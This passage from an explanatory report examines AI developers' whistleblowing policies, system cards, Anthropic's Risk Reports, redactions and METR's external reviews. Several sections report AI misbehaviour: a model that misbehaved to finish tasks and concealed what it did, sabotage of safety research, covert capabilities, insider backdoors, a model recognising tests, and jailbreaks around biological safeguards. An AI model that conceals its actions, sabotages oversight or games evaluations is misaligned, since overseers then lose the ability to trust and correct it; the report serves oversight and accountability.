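If internal reporting fails, an employee may want to warn the public. Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, two months after the OpenAI story broke. Under the current RSP, Anthropic may not impose such clauses on employees, former employees or job candidates in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. It can still offer agreements with a non-disparagement clause, but the clause must let people raise safety concerns and disclose that it exists. The right to disclose the clause prevents the secrecy that made OpenAI's old contracts hard to challenge.

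OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it no longer had non-disparagement clauses except where it and an employee had agreed not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality terms could still restrict some public disclosures, but not reports made internally or to regulators. Google gave a similar answer.

A former employee may be free to call a company reckless but not to publish the confidential test results that would prove it. Companies have good reasons to protect some of those results, especially any that would help someone build a weapon. But a warning without evidence is easy to dismiss, so a right to criticise is not enough by itself.

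Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote a memoir critical of the company, *Careless People*. According to the Future of Life Institute, an emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The dispute was not about AI safety, but Meta's AI researchers can see how the company treated a prominent critic. The institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but thinks the company's enforcement of the agreement undermines that policy.

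### How the policies score

The Future of Life Institute has scored the policies three times as part of its *AI Safety Index*. It uses 29 criteria based on international whistleblowing standards, with some additions for AI, and marks each from 0 to 10. The criteria fall into five groups:

- **Reporting channels:** who can report, to whom, about what, and whether they can do so anonymously
- **Protection:** confidentiality, safeguards against retaliation and exceptions to non-disparagement clauses
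- **Investigation:** impartial recipients, qualified investigators, deadlines and appeals
- **Governance of the system:** training, secure records, outside audits and measures of whether the system works
- **AI safety:** protection for reporting breaches of a safety framework, poor risk management or the deception of outside evaluators

The overall score is the average of the five groups. A company receives 0 for any criterion on which the institute finds no information.

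| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Not scored | Not scored | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For comparison, the Future of Life Institute (2025) scored ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems, at 8.35 in July 2025. Even the best AI companies still score well below that.

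Google ranked first in November 2025 even though it had no public policy, because the institute also counts companies' survey answers. Anthropic's score also came largely from its survey answers, since it did not publish its policy until December. Of the five American companies, only Meta did not answer the survey in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). It answered in 2026, and its score more than doubled. Some of that increase probably reflects new information about Meta's system rather than improvements to it.

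The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. In July 2026, the institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy clearly offers this and the institute had given it 10 in November. Restoring those points would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, the same as Google's. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI found no such process in the policy.

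In the July 2026 scores, no company received any points for measuring whether its reporting system works or for having it independently certified. None promised to watch for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. Meta received the only points under the criteria on governance of the system, for training its staff.

### The campaign for published policies

AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. It asks companies to publish their full whistleblowing policies, which it calls Level 1 transparency. Level 2 means also publishing evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and surveys of the people who used it.

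The companies have responded differently to AIWI's campaign. OpenAI discussed AIWI's criticisms of its 2024 policy with the group and said it was already revising the policy when it received them. Anthropic published its policy. Another AI company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter about the campaign. Neither Meta nor Alphabet answered when Transformer asked whether it would publish a policy.

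AIWI judged OpenAI's revised 13-page whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. The revision at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. For example, it gave the Compliance team the central role, which reduced the legal team's conflict of interest. But AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance was from the company's lawyers and executives. It also doubted that employees could enforce the policy's promises against retaliation in court, except where the law already protects them.

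Anthropic committed in its 2025 policy to monitor compliance and conduct internal and external reviews. AIWI welcomed the commitment as a first for a frontier developer, but Anthropic had not promised to publish the results, so it had not reached Level 2 either.

Executives' worries about whistleblowing are a poor reason to keep a reporting procedure secret. According to Transformer, executives fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, or that the company will become impossible to manage. These worries have some basis, but they concern what employees may disclose. AIWI argues that whistleblowing policies contain no valuable technical information, and notes that companies such as ASML and Heineken publish theirs. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

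### Do insiders know and trust the channels?

Limited evidence suggests that many employees of frontier AI developers do not know about their company's whistleblowing system or do not understand it. AIWI found this among a large share of the current and former employees and contractors it interviewed. In an anonymous survey, one insider said it felt uncomfortable to ask about the procedures directly. Another expected that using the official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone had taken whistleblowing training.

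AIWI gives no sample sizes or percentages for these interviews, and people who agree to speak to a whistleblower support group may be more distrustful than their colleagues. So the answers show that the problem exists, but not how common it is or whether it is worse at one company than another. The interviews also appear to predate the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI now publish, and those policies may have made more staff aware of their options.

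Employees have reasons to be wary of reporting internally. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. That is partly because internal reporting is common, and about three-quarters of the people who received awards from the commission had also tried internal channels first. An employer is also less likely to retaliate against someone who goes straight to a regulator, since it may never learn who they are. Still, an internal report carries some risk, and the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels.

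AIWI is less categorical and recommends talking to an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. It also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. Before deciding whether to report anyone, the engineer who is unsure about the skipped test could use it to ask whether skipping that kind of test is dangerous.

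Companies also lose when staff avoid the channels. A 2020 George Washington University study, cited by AIWI, examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. This does not prove that the reports prevented the trouble, since well-run firms may encourage people to speak up. Still, a company should not treat a lack of reports as a good sign.

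A frontier developer could use an anonymous survey to find out fairly inexpensively whether its staff trust the reporting system. The Future of Life Institute suggests a target of at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. None of the companies it assesses is known to have published such a survey.

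## What do companies publish about the capabilities and risks of their models?

When they release a major model, most frontier developers publish a system card that describes what the model can do and how they tested it. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it judges how dangerous its models are as a group, including some that only its staff can use. Outsiders learn most of what they know about these risks from such documents.

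### The main kinds of report

The reports differ mainly in what prompts them. Anthropic has used all the kinds in this table.

| Report | What prompts it | What it covers | When Anthropic has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The release of a model | The model's tests, abilities and safeguards | With its model releases |
| Capability Report | An assessment of a model against the capability thresholds | Test results and the case that the model is far enough below a threshold | October 2024 to February 2026 |
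| Safeguards Report | A model that needs stronger protection | Evidence that the safeguards meet the required standard | October 2024 to February 2026 |
| Sabotage risk report | A model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 | The risk that the model will tamper with an organisation's work | A pilot in October 2025, then February 2026 |
| Risk Report | The calendar: one every three to six months | All the main catastrophic risks from all covered models | Since February 2026 |
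| Analysis of a single model | A big advance in ability or risk between Risk Reports | How the new model changes the earlier assessment | Since 2026 |

The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, is a typical example of what companies publish. Anthropic tested the model on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, and concluded that the new model was no more advanced than the company's most capable model. Six days later the company corrected the card because one test had allowed the model unlimited text rather than a million tokens (word fragments), a detail that affects how much weight readers should give the score.

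A system card is a poor guide to a company's overall risk, because that risk also depends on security, the safeguards around the model and the other models the company is running. Anthropic's Capability and Safeguards Reports covered some of this, but they were written for the company's leaders. Anthropic promised the public only "key information" from the assessments, without sensitive details.

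The sabotage risk reports were the first public reports to include a lengthy argument about how much danger remained. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access inside an organisation to manipulate or tamper with the organisation's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by distorting the results of safety research. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found the risk very low but not fully negligible, and described the report as practice for obligations that the company might face later. Anthropic published the report on 28 October 2025, together with a review by two named employees and another by METR, but Anthropic (2025) had relied largely on the situation up to 20 August.

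Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of the time required a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of misalignment for any model that could automate enough AI research. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below that threshold but found this increasingly hard to establish. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model reached the threshold. This seems a sensible way to handle an ambiguous test, because the company did the extra work without first having to settle whether the model had reached the threshold.

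Anthropic published its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced the Risk Report, a larger document that covers sabotage in one chapter.

A new model can also change the risk assessment between two Risk Reports. In April 2026, Anthropic published a separate risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had seen the model misbehave to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases concealed what they were doing. Anthropic still rated the risk of serious harm from misalignment as very low, but higher than for previous models.

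Anthropic publishes two other documents alongside its Risk Reports. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic reports whether it met them. The annual Public Benefit Report has a wider scope. In the first edition, Anthropic (2026) assesses its progress towards five aims, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to spreading AI's benefits, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust adds a closing commentary. The Risk Reports give more information about whether a particular model is dangerous.

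### What a Risk Report must contain

Version 3.4 of the RSP requires Anthropic to cover these subjects:

- **Threat models:** how the company chooses which catastrophic risks to assess, and how its models could contribute to each
- **Evidence:** the results of tests on each covered model's abilities and behaviour
- **Safeguards:** what protection is in place and how well it works
- **Remaining risk:** how much danger is left for each threat after the safeguards, and overall
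- **Benefits:** whether the good that the company expects to do justifies the risks, and why
- **Plans:** how it will go on watching for the risks and reducing them
- **Past decisions:** changes to the safeguards since the last report, decisions to use new models internally, and safety goals that the company changed or missed

One threat model in Anthropic's February 2026 report is that individuals or small groups with limited resources use Claude to make a known biological or chemical weapon. As evidence, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a high level of knowledge in both fields. The model had ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic vetted the users it exempted from the classifiers. Much of the remaining risk came from jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get around the safeguards. Anthropic was most concerned about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many requests,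 and it looked for evidence of how easily people could find one and how quickly the company could fix it. It rated the remaining risk as very low but not negligible.

Anthropic's February report covers benefits in much less detail than risks. It has about 45 pages on sabotage and about four on the benefits of being a frontier company, such as making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI. The final judgment that the benefits outweigh the risks shares a page with three other headings. That judgment concerns the company's work as a whole, so a reader can't tell whether the benefits of a particular model justified its release, a decision executives have to make several times a year.

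The duty to report on past practice may prove more useful. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it commits to follow that description or to track and report noteworthy departures from it. If it reports that it monitors all internal use of a model, then switches the monitoring off for a month to save computing power, it should disclose this in the next report and discuss whether the risk increased. An employee who notices the change can also point to the description as a written standard.

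Each report must cover every model in public use on its coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. It must also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, these include any models that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human involvement.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

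Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and has a coverage date of 15 July. It did not have to assess Claude Opus 5, which came out after that date. The next report is not due until February 2027, and an interval that long matters when models improve this quickly.

The change that attracted most attention was in the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, which Anthropic raised from "very low" to "low". Anthropic supported the rating with an argument in eight numbered claims. It begins by treating risk as a quantity that can be broken into parts:

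risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

For instance, if a dangerous form of misalignment had a 1% chance of existing, and monitoring would prevent 90% of the harm, the expected harm would be 0.1% of the full amount. These numbers are illustrative, because Anthropic mostly uses words such as "unlikely" and "low" instead of numbers in its arguments.

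The company applies this reasoning to three kinds of misalignment:

- **Known misalignment** is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. It expects little catastrophic harm from this and thinks its safeguards would probably stop most of it.
- **Unknown, pervasive misalignment** would affect a model's behaviour across many situations. Anthropic considers this very unlikely, because it would probably have noticed during training or testing. It is less sure that it could prevent the harm.
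- **Unknown, context-dependent misalignment** would appear only in particular circumstances, so tests could miss it. Anthropic thinks the expected harm is low, but with less confidence.

Nearly all of Anthropic's argument depends on the first of its eight claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If the models could reason and act without leaving evidence, finding none in tests and monitoring would mean very little. Anthropic lists this among the argument's limitations.

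The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the claim for current models but disputes some of the conclusions Anthropic draws from it. For example, Anthropic thinks it is "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from pervasive misalignment that it has not noticed. thezvi replies that if Anthropic had missed such a problem, it would probably not have prevented the harm either. That objection is convincing, although Anthropic's conclusion relies more on the problem being rare than on the company's ability to contain it.

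There is also some doubt about why the rating went up. Anthropic said that incidents in cybersecurity testing had made it less certain, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". But one of the eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor planted by an insider, is "low". As thezvi points out, the overall risk can't be lower than that. If so, Anthropic chose the rating its argument supported and was not being especially cautious.

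METR reviewed the report's sections on misalignment and automated research. In the second review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

#### The unreleased models

Anthropic disclosed two internal models in the August report, which it called Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 is similar to Claude Mythos 5, and the company did not expect to use it widely. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. Axios noted in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic was not slowing its development of AI more broadly.

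The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. On Anthropic's general index of ability, it scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, a gap that thezvi equates to roughly a month of progress. On a test of whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. thezvi suspects that Anthropic built it for internal work and did not give it a full set of general skills. It might also have been too dangerous to release, or too useful to competitors.

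The Next Web reports that Model 2 had not gone through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release. An internal model can therefore be more capable than any model on sale and less thoroughly tested. Without the Risk Report, the public might not have known that Model 2 existed, because a model that is never released may never get a system card.

#### Disagreement and corrections

Unusually, the report reveals part of a dispute among Anthropic's leaders. The company let a copy of Mythos 5 read its internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misalignment section misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After a 24-minute review, the model noted that it had a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and called the section candid and largely faithful.

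It also made three criticisms, which Anthropic published:

- One part of the section was more reassuring than the full record justified.
- A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had removed all mention of an incident that it could have described in general terms.

According to the same review, the decision to raise the risk rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth discussing further if there had been more time.

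This is more than most companies reveal, but readers still do not learn who disagreed, how many did or what they argued. The RSP requires the company to send internal criticism to the board and the trust, but does not require it to publish that criticism. An AI reviewer is also an odd substitute for a dissenting employee, because although it can read a lot quickly, Anthropic trained it and chose what to ask it. Two employees signed the review that accompanied the 2025 pilot, so readers knew whose judgment they were getting.

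Anthropic also corrected one of the four risk ratings in its previous report, from February. It had overlooked a gap in its biological safeguards on the platforms where contractors rate its models, and it now thinks the risk at the time was low, not "very low" as it had published. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had questioned another of the four ratings because it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion.

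The two reports are harder to compare because Anthropic changed some of the definitions in between. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can replace scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic said its models did not meet the new threshold but might significantly help people trying to make these weapons. The second finding is more worrying, and a reader who saw only that the models were below the threshold would miss it.

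The evidence on automated research has also become less clear. The Next Web reports that Claude writes a large majority of the new code in Anthropic's production systems, and that the company thought this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. But Anthropic's clearest tests could no longer measure improvements, because the models already scored so well on them. Judgments about the most important threshold therefore depend increasingly on what staff observe in their own work, which outsiders can't repeat.

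thezvi began as a sceptic of the Risk Reports and now thinks they are valuable, because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. There are still large omissions. Anthropic does not treat cyberattacks as one of the main threats, and it assesses the misalignment risk from its present models without forecasting the risk from the next ones.

### How the other companies' reports compare

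No other company in the table below publishes a close equivalent of the Risk Report. The documents have different dates, and several of the companies have since released newer models.

| Company and document | Internal models? | Overall risk level? | Dissent? | Reasons for release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Report (August 2026) | Yes, two | Yes, by type of risk | Briefly, through Claude's review | Yes, for the company's work as a whole |
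| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 System Card (November 2026) | Mainly in separate posts | No; capability levels in three categories | None known | Partly, through test results and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, safety framework report on Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | No | No; a finding for each kind of capability | No | Mainly that the model had not reached a critical level |
| Meta, launch announcement for Muse Spark (April 2026) | No | No; risks judged to be within Meta's limits | An outside tester's concern | Yes, briefly |
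| xAI, Grok 4 model card (August 2025) | No | No; scores on individual tests | No | Mainly test results and safeguards |
| Microsoft, Responsible AI Transparency Report (2025) | No | No | No | Describes the general process |
| DeepSeek, R1 paper in *Nature* (September 2025) | No | A general safety level, mostly for harmful content | No | No |

OpenAI rates its models on what they could do without safeguards, and it rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks. Anthropic rates the danger that it thinks remains once the safeguards are working. The same model could be "Critical" in OpenAI's terms and "low" risk in Anthropic's, so the two labels can't be used to tell which company's models are safer.

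OpenAI has described some unreleased models in blog posts, including the one it temporarily withdrew from staff because of its behaviour on long tasks. These posts can be very informative, but OpenAI chooses when to write them. Regular reporting makes it harder for a company to keep quiet about problems.

A system card also reveals little about what its writers thought of the release. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". thezvi thought that the card for Astra, whose lead writer was Robinson, was alarming to anyone who read it closely. But readers learned that Robinson was unhappy only when he resigned, and they should have been able to learn it sooner.

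Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro states whether the model had reached a critical level for each danger in the company's Frontier Safety Framework. This makes it easy to see how Google applied its own rules. The report is less helpful for judging the danger from a model just below a critical level, or from several moderate risks combined.

When Meta announced Muse Spark, it explained why it was releasing the model despite an awkward finding. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had found that the model very often recognised when it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Meta investigated and decided that this was not a reason to hold the model back. The explanation is short, but readers can at least see what worried the company and disagree with its answer.

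xAI's cards mostly consist of scores, for example on how often Grok answers harmful requests or gives dishonest answers. Microsoft's annual report is about how the company manages AI products in general. Its 2025 framework promises to publish the abilities, limitations and risk classification of its own frontier models, so that information would have to come in separate documents.

DeepSeek published a safety assessment of its R1 model eight months after releasing it, when the paper on the model appeared in *Nature*. The company judged the model's safety to be moderate on its own, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with a system that filtered risky exchanges. The assessment was useful but mostly covered harmful content, not abilities that could cause a catastrophe. Shanghai AI Laboratory came closer to the American reports in July 2025, when it tested models from several developers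 for severe risks and found that none had entered its red zone. As an outsider, it could not report on the developers' unreleased models.

### Late, thin and missing system cards

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-known case of a late model card. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, but did not publish a model card until 16 April. The first version was only a few pages long and, as TechCrunch reported, did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Google added more about its testing later that month.

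Google told TechCrunch that it had not published a model card at first because the release was "experimental", and that it had already tested the model for safety. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting them, and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

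The main question is whether an experimental release counts as a release. Google's explanation is weak because the label makes little difference to the risk once anyone with a free account can use the model. A malicious user could do the same harm with an experimental model as with a finished one. A company does have some reason to treat an early version differently, since it may still change the model and would then have to repeat the tests.

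OpenAI also delayed or skipped system cards in 2025. It launched its research agent, deep research, on 2 February and published the system card more than three weeks later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without one, saying that the model was not at the frontier. That is a better argument than Google's, because a model weaker than its predecessors usually adds little new danger. However, it lets the company decide which models need a report, and outsiders have no test results to check that decision against.

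xAI waited longer. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, calling it the most intelligent model in the world, and published a model card on 20 August. A claim that the model was too weak to need a report was obviously not available to xAI.

Companies' reporting has improved in 2026, though unevenly. Anthropic published a full system card for Claude Mythos Preview although it did not release the model to the public. The company also now has to revisit its earlier assessments every few months. Since January, California has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, which makes a delay like Google's much riskier.

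Reporting has improved least for internal models. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to analyse an internal model that poses significantly greater risk, but the period starts when the company decides that the risk is that much greater, not when staff begin to use the model. The other companies in the table make no comparable public promise in the frameworks described here. In August, The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of failures in its safeguards.

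## What is redacted from the public reports, and can outsiders check it?

Anthropic removes some material from its public Risk Reports for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, and must disclose each removal. Outsiders cannot see what is missing, so they depend on Anthropic's staff and the few reviewers it allows to read more. METR has published reviews of Anthropic's reports since October 2025. In November 2026 it also published a study of how fast the company's research was moving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from that study.

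### What Anthropic can remove

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gives four grounds for redaction:

- **Law:** export controls, national security restrictions or contracts with other organisations may forbid disclosure.
- **Intellectual property:** the material would reveal trade secrets, technical details of models and training, or other confidential business information.
- **Public safety:** someone could use the information to cause harm.
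- **Privacy:** the material would expose personal information about individuals.

Anthropic states that its reasons "include but are not limited to" these four. In practice it would rarely need a fifth, because intellectual property covers so much. Almost everything about how a frontier developer trains its models is confidential, including facts that readers may need to judge the risk. For example, if Anthropic argues that its training method makes a model unlikely to hide its reasoning, safety researchers will want to know the method, but publishing it would also reveal it to competitors.

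Public safety is easier to defend as a reason for redaction. If a test showed which step in making a pathogen a model could help with most, the details would be useful to people who want to cause harm.

Since July 2026, the RSP has required Anthropic to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version. The company also aims to give a brief reason for each, but warns that many will be very general. It had already marked redactions in its February 2026 Risk Report, where the table of contents lists one appendix only as redacted, without giving its topic.

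The duty to disclose redactions does not help if the drafters leave an awkward fact out from the start, because then there is no redaction to disclose.

### Who sees the full report inside the company

Anthropic relies on the employees who can read the full report to raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. For example, an engineer who works on monitoring might recognise that a missing paragraph describes an embarrassing failure rather than a trade secret.

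Since July 2026, the guaranteed readership has been 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance. That is less than 4% of the people who worked at the company in September, although Anthropic may include more employees.

Anthropic says it made the change because some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows. This concern is reasonable, because if thousands of people can read a secret, any one of them could leak it through carelessness or disloyalty. The smaller readership could also make the full report more candid. If drafters expect every employee to read the report, they may leave out the most sensitive facts, and then the directors and trustees would not see them either.

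Anthropic itself says that most staff may now miss information that matters to the risk assessment. The policy doesn't specify who chooses the 200 employees or which teams they come from. If most of them are senior managers or people who helped write the report, they will have less reason to object to it than other staff. An engineer who could spot a mistake in a particular passage might never see that passage.

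### When Anthropic must use an outside reviewer

An external review is required only if a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) requests one.

A report is significantly redacted if the missing information would matter to a reasonable outside safety researcher, and if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with its conclusions. Outside researchers can't make this judgment without seeing the missing text. The policy leaves the judgment to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the chief executive, the board or the trust.

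A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It crosses that threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It also crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

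Doubling the rate of progress squares the total improvement over a given period, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in that period, for a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, it would make two ninefold improvements in the same time, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

Under these rules, Anthropic doesn't need a reviewer for a report on a highly capable model if it publishes nearly everything. That exemption is sensible, since anyone could then examine the evidence. A heavily redacted report is also exempt if the company believes its models are below the threshold, which is harder to justify. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE. Outsiders would most want to check that conclusion, but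 because of it, no review was required. Anthropic had METR review parts of the report anyway.

#### Who can be a reviewer

Reviewers need experience in testing AI models for dangerous abilities and must understand how such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continuing to work with it and similar companies. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic.

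METR seems to meet the financial conditions. It relies on donations and does not accept payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Updates* page lists about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. But METR acknowledges that AI companies, including Anthropic, have given it access to their models and free use of them. It could survive without Anthropic's money but could not do this kind of work without Anthropic's cooperation, which a harsh review might put at risk. METR's critical review in May 2026 evidently did not harm that cooperation, because in August Anthropic let it begin a much deeper investigation.

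#### What reviewers see and when

Reviewers must receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic can withhold a passage from them only if the law forbids sharing it or if sharing it would endanger the company's legal rights. It cannot withhold a passage merely because it is sensitive or might leak. Different organisations can review different sections, as long as every section goes to at least one of them.

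Sharing the full report carries some risk, because anyone who holds it becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either case.

Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. Reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, explain any disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also assess the redactions, including whether Anthropic has balanced its own interests fairly against the public's and whether the redacted material is relevant to any of their disagreements. They cannot reveal confidential information, but are otherwise free to criticise the report or Anthropic's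 conduct during the review.

The executives normally approve the report before a reviewer receives it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust see the report, and that it may require this later.

Anthropic published its August 2026 report on 14 August. METR published its voluntary review of the misalignment section 67 days later, on 20 October, and that of the automated research section 83 days later, on 5 November. The 30-day target did not bind METR, and it would run from the day METR received the text. But a long delay makes a review less useful. By November Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

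### METR's reviews from October 2025 to May 2026

METR's first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, and its internal review. METR then asked about the arguments and obtained more non-public evidence, partly in writing and partly in conversations with staff. According to METR, both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. METR could therefore influence the report before it was published.

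METR agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment that the risk was very low, though not with every part of the argument. It also warned that its methods would not have been reliable against a developer trying to game the review. It had to assume that Anthropic was answering honestly and not steering it away from the worst evidence.

The second review, published on 12 March 2026, covered the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) says it received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had said it would ask all its reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate, and with only five passages, a reviewer could consider each one separately.

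METR also had some evidence that did not depend on what Anthropic chose to share. It had measured Opus 4.6's time horizon, the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR had not collected these results for the review, but they informed its view of the model's abilities and tendency to cheat.

Anthropic was still revising the sabotage report while METR reviewed it, so METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the public version of 11 February and one of a document it had received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the newer document, and promised another review if the final wording changed its opinion. Without these steps, readers might rely on an endorsement of a text they have not seen.

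In the third review, on 8 May, METR (2026) explained why it thought Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating for automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report.

Much of the criticism concerned Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR had particular reason to distrust such surveys because experienced programmers in a trial it ran in 2025 believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%.

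METR also found that Anthropic's main argument did not properly account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The omission was serious because such acceleration is one of the two ways to reach the threshold.

Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in this section. But METR noted that the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey, which Anthropic only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

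A report can contain few redactions and still be impossible to check. The RSP's definition of "significantly redacted" covers only information omitted through redactions, so a report that summarises its evidence might not count as significantly redacted, even if it leaves out the same facts.

### The same reviewer at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. They also shared non-public information about how they controlled their agents. At Anthropic, a METR researcher spent weeks working inside the company with access to its internal systems, according to METR (2026).

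METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company could approve which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public report, according to METR's announcement, reposted by Backlist as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. But METR compared the companies and wrote the conclusions.

The public report opens with a short statement on redactions. METR says that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies removed no information that was important to its conclusions. This is useful to readers. They still have to trust METR, but they know it was not forced to hide the main reasons for its findings.

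### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR could not give readers the same assurance in November. On the 5th it published two documents about how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research.

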